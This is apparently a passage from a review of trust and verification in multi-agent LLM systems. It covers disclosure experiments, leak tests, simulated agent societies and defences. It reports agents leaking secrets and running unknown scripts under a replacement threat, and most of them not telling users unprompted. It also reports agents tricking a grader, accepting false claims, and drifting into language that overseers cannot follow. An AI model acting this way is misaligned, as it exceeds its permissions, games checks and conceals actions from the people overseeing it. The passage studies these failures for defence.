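Over-exposure rose with the trust setting in every row. The framework mattered nearly as much at the low setting, where DeepSeek over-exposed information three times as often under AutoGen as under AgentScope. Urgent or unexpected requests led to more over-exposure (41%) than impersonation did (20%), probably because the impersonators gave themselves away.

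In this design, the "trust" setting controls how strict the disclosure rules are, how readily the agent refuses or verifies a request, and how much detail it adds to its replies. Finding more disclosure after loosening the disclosure rules shows that the setting works, but not that an agent will tell a partner more once it comes to trust that partner through experience. To test that, an experimenter would keep the rules fixed, vary only the partner's record, and count the disclosures.

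The claimed benefit of trust is also in doubt. The study reports that task success rises along with risk, but its success rates for Llama-3-8B are the same as that model's over-exposure rates (0.05, 0.22 and 0.71), so they can't be evidence of a trade-off between success and risk.

An agent may become less discreet with repeated contact, even if no one changes its settings. *Got a Secret?* (Priyanshu, Vijay and Pahwa, 2026) simulated a month on a social network with thousands of language-model agents. The agents violated privacy more in social exchanges of several turns than in single-turn tests. A developer who tests an agent with one request at a time may therefore underestimate how much it will reveal in a longer exchange. The result doesn't show that trust is the cause, because longer exchanges also give the other agents more chances to ask.

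### Giving up a secret in exchange for help

An agent may hand over information to get something in return. TechRadar's *Replacement threat drives AI agents to execute unauthorized scripts* describes a test at the company AE Studio in which coding agents had to repair a faulty pricing service while keeping an access token secret. A forum of 24 other agents had the solution, but would share it only with an agent that gave up the token and ran an unfamiliar script.

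Across 181 trials, the agents gave up the token in 15% and ran the script in 24%, compared with 2% and 0% on ordinary forums. Results varied widely by model. GPT-6.1-Sol refused in all 50 of its trials, though its true compliance rate could still be as high as about 6%. DeepSeek V4 Flash and GLM-5.3, which are cheaper to run, accounted for much of the leaked material.

It is doubtful that this test measures trust. An agent that hands over the token gains the value of finishing the job, V, and risks a loss, L, if the forum misuses the token. If it thinks the forum is honest with probability q, and will provide the solution either way, the trade is worthwhile when:

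q > 1 − V/L

With L = 10 and V = 2, the agent needs to be 80% sure that the forum is honest. If finishing the job becomes worth 5, it needs to be only 50% sure. An agent that thinks the forum is 60% likely to be honest will refuse in the first case and accept in the second, even though its trust hasn't changed.

AE Studio made one such comparison by telling some agents that this was their last attempt and that another agent would replace them if they failed. Of these, 34% ran the script, compared with 19% of those under no such pressure. The threat gave the agents no information about the forum, so the higher rate fits bargaining better than trust. An agent might also have cared little about the secret from the start. To measure trust, the researchers could keep the pressure and the offer the same and vary the forum's record, for example by showing some agents that it had kept earlier secrets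 and others that it had not.

The agents rarely volunteered what they had done. Of the 43 that gave up the token, eight told their users without prompting, and all 43 admitted it when asked. Of 117 script runs, agents disclosed 15 unprompted and admitted 109 when asked. These counts must include more than the 181 trials, or several incidents per trial, because 15% of 181 is only about 27. On this evidence, asking an agent afterwards whether it shared anything is an easy and useful check, although by then the secret has already been shared.

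### Claims that spread without a check

A false claim is more dangerous in a group than between two agents, because each agent that passes it on may assume that another has checked it. Suppose a false claim passes through five agents, each of which has a 20% chance of checking it, and a check exposes it 90% of the time. The claim survives with probability (1 − 0.2 × 0.9)⁵, or about 37%. If each agent checks only 5% of the time because it expects the others to check, the claim survives about 79% of the time.

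Once the claim is in a shared record, it can outlast the conversation it came from. Later agents see it in their context next to facts that somebody did check. If several of them repeat it in their own notes, a search of those notes will return what looks like independent confirmation.

The company Emergence has tried to observe such effects over long periods. Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) argue in *Emergence World* that most tests give agents one task in a clean environment and score them within hours, whereas agents at work may run for weeks or months. Their platform leaves agents running in a simulated world. In September 2026 the company released the results of a second simulation, Emergence World 2, which exposed agents to shocks such as phishing attacks and misinformation campaigns.

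*AI agents lied, stole and voted to 'kill' peers in simulated experiment* (Barkley, 2026) reports that agents in one scenario accepted false information from other agents without checking it and voted to "kill" another agent. Removing a group member has a large L, so checking would have been worthwhile even if the agents had good reason to believe one another.

Barkley describes seven identical worlds, each run by different models, while *Πράκτορες ΑΙ δημιούργησαν τη δική τους ακατάληπτη γλώσσα σε ψηφιακό κόσμο*, on the Greek site Gazzetta.gr, describes eight. Both cover a 16-day run of Emergence World 2, so they are almost certainly about the same study. Gazzetta.gr names seven models, and an eighth world that mixed them would explain the difference, but neither account mentions one.

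According to Gazzetta.gr, the agents also developed their own vocabulary, and the researchers could not understand roughly 40% to 55% of messages in the worlds run by Gemini, ChatGPT and Claude. Some of the new terms were useful, such as "clean zero" for a confirmed absence of a signal. The term saves words, but an agent or human supervisor who reads it later cannot tell who confirmed the absence, or how.

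These findings are weak evidence about how often agents accept false claims. They come from the company itself, each world seems to have run only once, and the published accounts don't include the rate at which agents accepted or rejected false claims. It is also unclear what the agents would have had to do to check a claim. The simulation shows that such failures can happen in a long-running group, but it provides little evidence about which models are prone to them.

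Google DeepMind's *A Case Study on Emergent Cheating and Whistleblowing in Autonomous Research Swarms* (September 2026) traced how cheating spread through a group of agents. According to The Indian Express' *AI agents cheat, can they also catch cheaters?*, 100 agents worked on mathematical conjectures with a message board and a shared library. Within an hour, some had found a way to trick the grader, for example by turning an unsolved conjecture into a trivial statement. The trick spread through the library and private messages, and the pool of unsolved problems shrank. Other agents used the same channels to audit the fraudulent proofs, warn their peers and propose fixes to the grader.

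A shared record can therefore spread corrections as well as errors, if some agents examine the work itself. The DeepMind researchers advise against cutting off communication, because agents may then set up channels that nobody monitors. They recommend structured channels that people can audit. The Hugging Face incident is consistent with their warning, but it differed from the DeepMind experiment in too many ways to show that restricting the agents caused them to hide.

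Making one agent responsible for checking each claim helps counter the assumption that others have checked it. In the five-agent example, a single appointed checker lets through 10% of false claims, compared with 37% when each agent checks a fifth of the time. A true claim gets one check on average either way. However, the other agents have to wait for the appointed agent before they can use the claim.

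### Scoring each message

An agent can score each message as it arrives instead of deciding whom to trust. Pengfei He and colleagues (2025) proposed doing this with a language model's attention, the mechanism that determines how strongly each part of a text influences the processing of the rest. They found that attention patterns differ between trustworthy and untrustworthy messages, and used the patterns to score each message on six aspects of trustworthiness. Their system combines these scores into a running record for each sender. In their experiments, it made groups of agents more robust to malicious messages.

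Unlike a reputation score, this method can catch a bad message from a partner with an excellent record. But it requires access to the model's internal workings, which companies that sell models over the internet do not normally provide. It also examines only the message, so a false claim that is fluent, relevant and consistent with the rest of the context may look just like a true one. Errors that models share are likely to be of this kind.

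False alarms are another problem. Suppose 20 messages in 1,000 are bad, and a scorer catches 90% of them but also flags 10% of good messages. It will flag 18 bad messages and 98 good ones. If the software deletes everything flagged, the agents lose more than five useful messages for every harmful one they avoid. If it sends flagged messages to be checked instead, the agents keep the useful ones, and only 116 messages need checking rather than all 1,000. A scorer of this quality is therefore more useful for deciding which messages to check than for deciding which to believe.

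### Checks that are really independent

A second check adds most when it could fail for different reasons from the first. Running the patch against a test suite is better in this respect than asking another language model to read it, because the test result doesn't depend on what the models learned in training. If no test exists, a reviewer built on a different model is the next best option, although Kim and colleagues' results suggest the gain will be limited. The second reviewer should also review the patch without seeing the first reviewer's verdict.

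An operator can estimate how independent two reviewers are by planting known errors in the work and counting how often both miss the same one. If each reviewer misses 20% of the errors and the misses are independent, both will miss about 4%. If both miss close to 20%, the second reviewer is catching almost none of the errors that the first misses.

Independent checks take time, and requiring all of them to pass can stop the work, as in the proof-search experiment, where technical faults in one of three models blocked most verdicts. Agents can also check too much, as models did when they bought needless tests in Chu and Huang's scenarios. It makes sense to reserve independent checks for decisions where an error would do a lot of harm, such as changes to the payment code or a vote to remove a member.

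### Limits that hold however trusted the partner is

An operator can also limit what an agent can give away, however much it trusts its partner. AE Studio's agents could leak the token only because they had it. Diogo de Lucena, the company's chief scientist, told The Register that people should assume outsiders can reach anything a model has access to, and should store secrets accordingly.

*The Trust Paradox* tests two such restrictions. One splits sensitive information among several agents and requires a minimum number of them to cooperate to reconstruct it, so no single agent can disclose all of it. The other adds a guardian agent that reviews requests and can reduce, refuse or query a disclosure. The table shows over-exposure rates at each trust setting.

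| Model and defence | Trust 0.1 | Trust 0.5 | Trust 0.9 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, no defence | 12% | 42% | 50% | 35% |
| DeepSeek, split information | 21% | 30% | 39% | 30% |
| DeepSeek, guardian | 10% | 33% | 40% | 28% |
| Llama-3-8B, no defence | 5% | 22% | 71% | 33% |
| Llama-3-8B, split information | 15% | 25% | 38% | 26% |
| Llama-3-8B, guardian | 9% | 24% | 36% | 23% |

At the highest trust setting, each defence roughly halved Llama-3-8B's over-exposure but cut DeepSeek's by only about a fifth. With either defence, both models still disclosed too much in more than a third of conversations at that setting. Splitting the information increased over-exposure at the lowest setting. The researchers attribute this to the extra messages that splitting requires, which their strict measure counts as slight exposure.

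The researchers prefer splitting as the main defence because it makes over-exposure depend least on trust. That is a poor reason, because over-exposure would not depend on trust in an agent that disclosed everything at every trust setting. The guardian had the lower average over-exposure rate for both models. The researchers also recommend combining the two defences, but they tested each one separately. Both defences add messages and delay.

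A permission that the software enforces is stricter than either defence, because the agent cannot get around it by persuasion, but it also slows legitimate work. Suppose full access to a system carries a 0.1% chance per job of a leak that does harm of 200, for an expected loss of 0.2. Limited access caps the harm at 10, which cuts the expected loss from leaks to 0.01, but adds a delay equivalent to a loss of 0.3, for a total of 0.31. If the coding agent has judged its partner correctly, the limit raises the expected loss per job by 0.11.

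But if the true chance of a leak is 2%, the expected loss per job is 4 with full access and only 0.5 with limited access. The limit then reduces the expected loss by 3.5, over 30 times the amount it adds when the trust is justified. A fixed limit therefore protects against the coding agent's own misjudgement, including misjudgement caused by a false reputation or a friendly conversation. It isn't worthwhile where the possible harm is small or the delay is long, and an operator that sets limits everywhere will lose much of what it hoped to gain from having agents cooperate.

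### Who can apply the controls

Many of these remedies assume that one organisation runs all the agents. The Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, examined that case in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025). It lists ways such systems fail, including monoculture collapse, where agents built on similar models fail together, and conformity bias, where agents reinforce one another's errors instead of judging for themselves.

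The institute prepared a follow-up for the Australian government, published in August 2026. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, sort deployments by how much common governance the agents have, because this determines who can apply a control:

- **Singular governance:** one organisation governs every agent. It can require reviewers to use different models, hide their verdicts from one another and set every permission.
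- **Federated governance:** several organisations share an environment under agreed rules. Each can restrict its own agents, but needs the others' consent for anything that affects theirs, and their incentives may conflict.
- **Open environments:** agents meet through public infrastructure with no central authority. Controls depend on shared standards, such as those for agent identity, and on collective action.

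The examples under singular governance apply the framework to the remedies discussed here. Reid and colleagues select risks and controls, weighted by the current evidence, and acknowledge that this evidence has gaps. They also warn that some oversight methods depend on properties of today's models that may not last. Reading agents' messages may be one such method, since it would stop working if groups of agents drifted into language that people cannot follow.

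In any of these settings, an organisation can have the software stop an agent before certain actions until a person approves them. This gives up much of the speed that made agents attractive. It may also fail when there are too many requests, and Reid and colleagues list oversight that becomes saturated faster than people can intervene among the risks of large systems. A person who receives hundreds of requests a day may start approving them unread, much as the coding agent stops testing a partner whose first ten patches worked.

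Shared errors are hardest to address in the open setting, because a company cannot make strangers' agents run on different models and may be unable to find out which models they use. It can still give its own agent few permissions and test whatever the agent receives.
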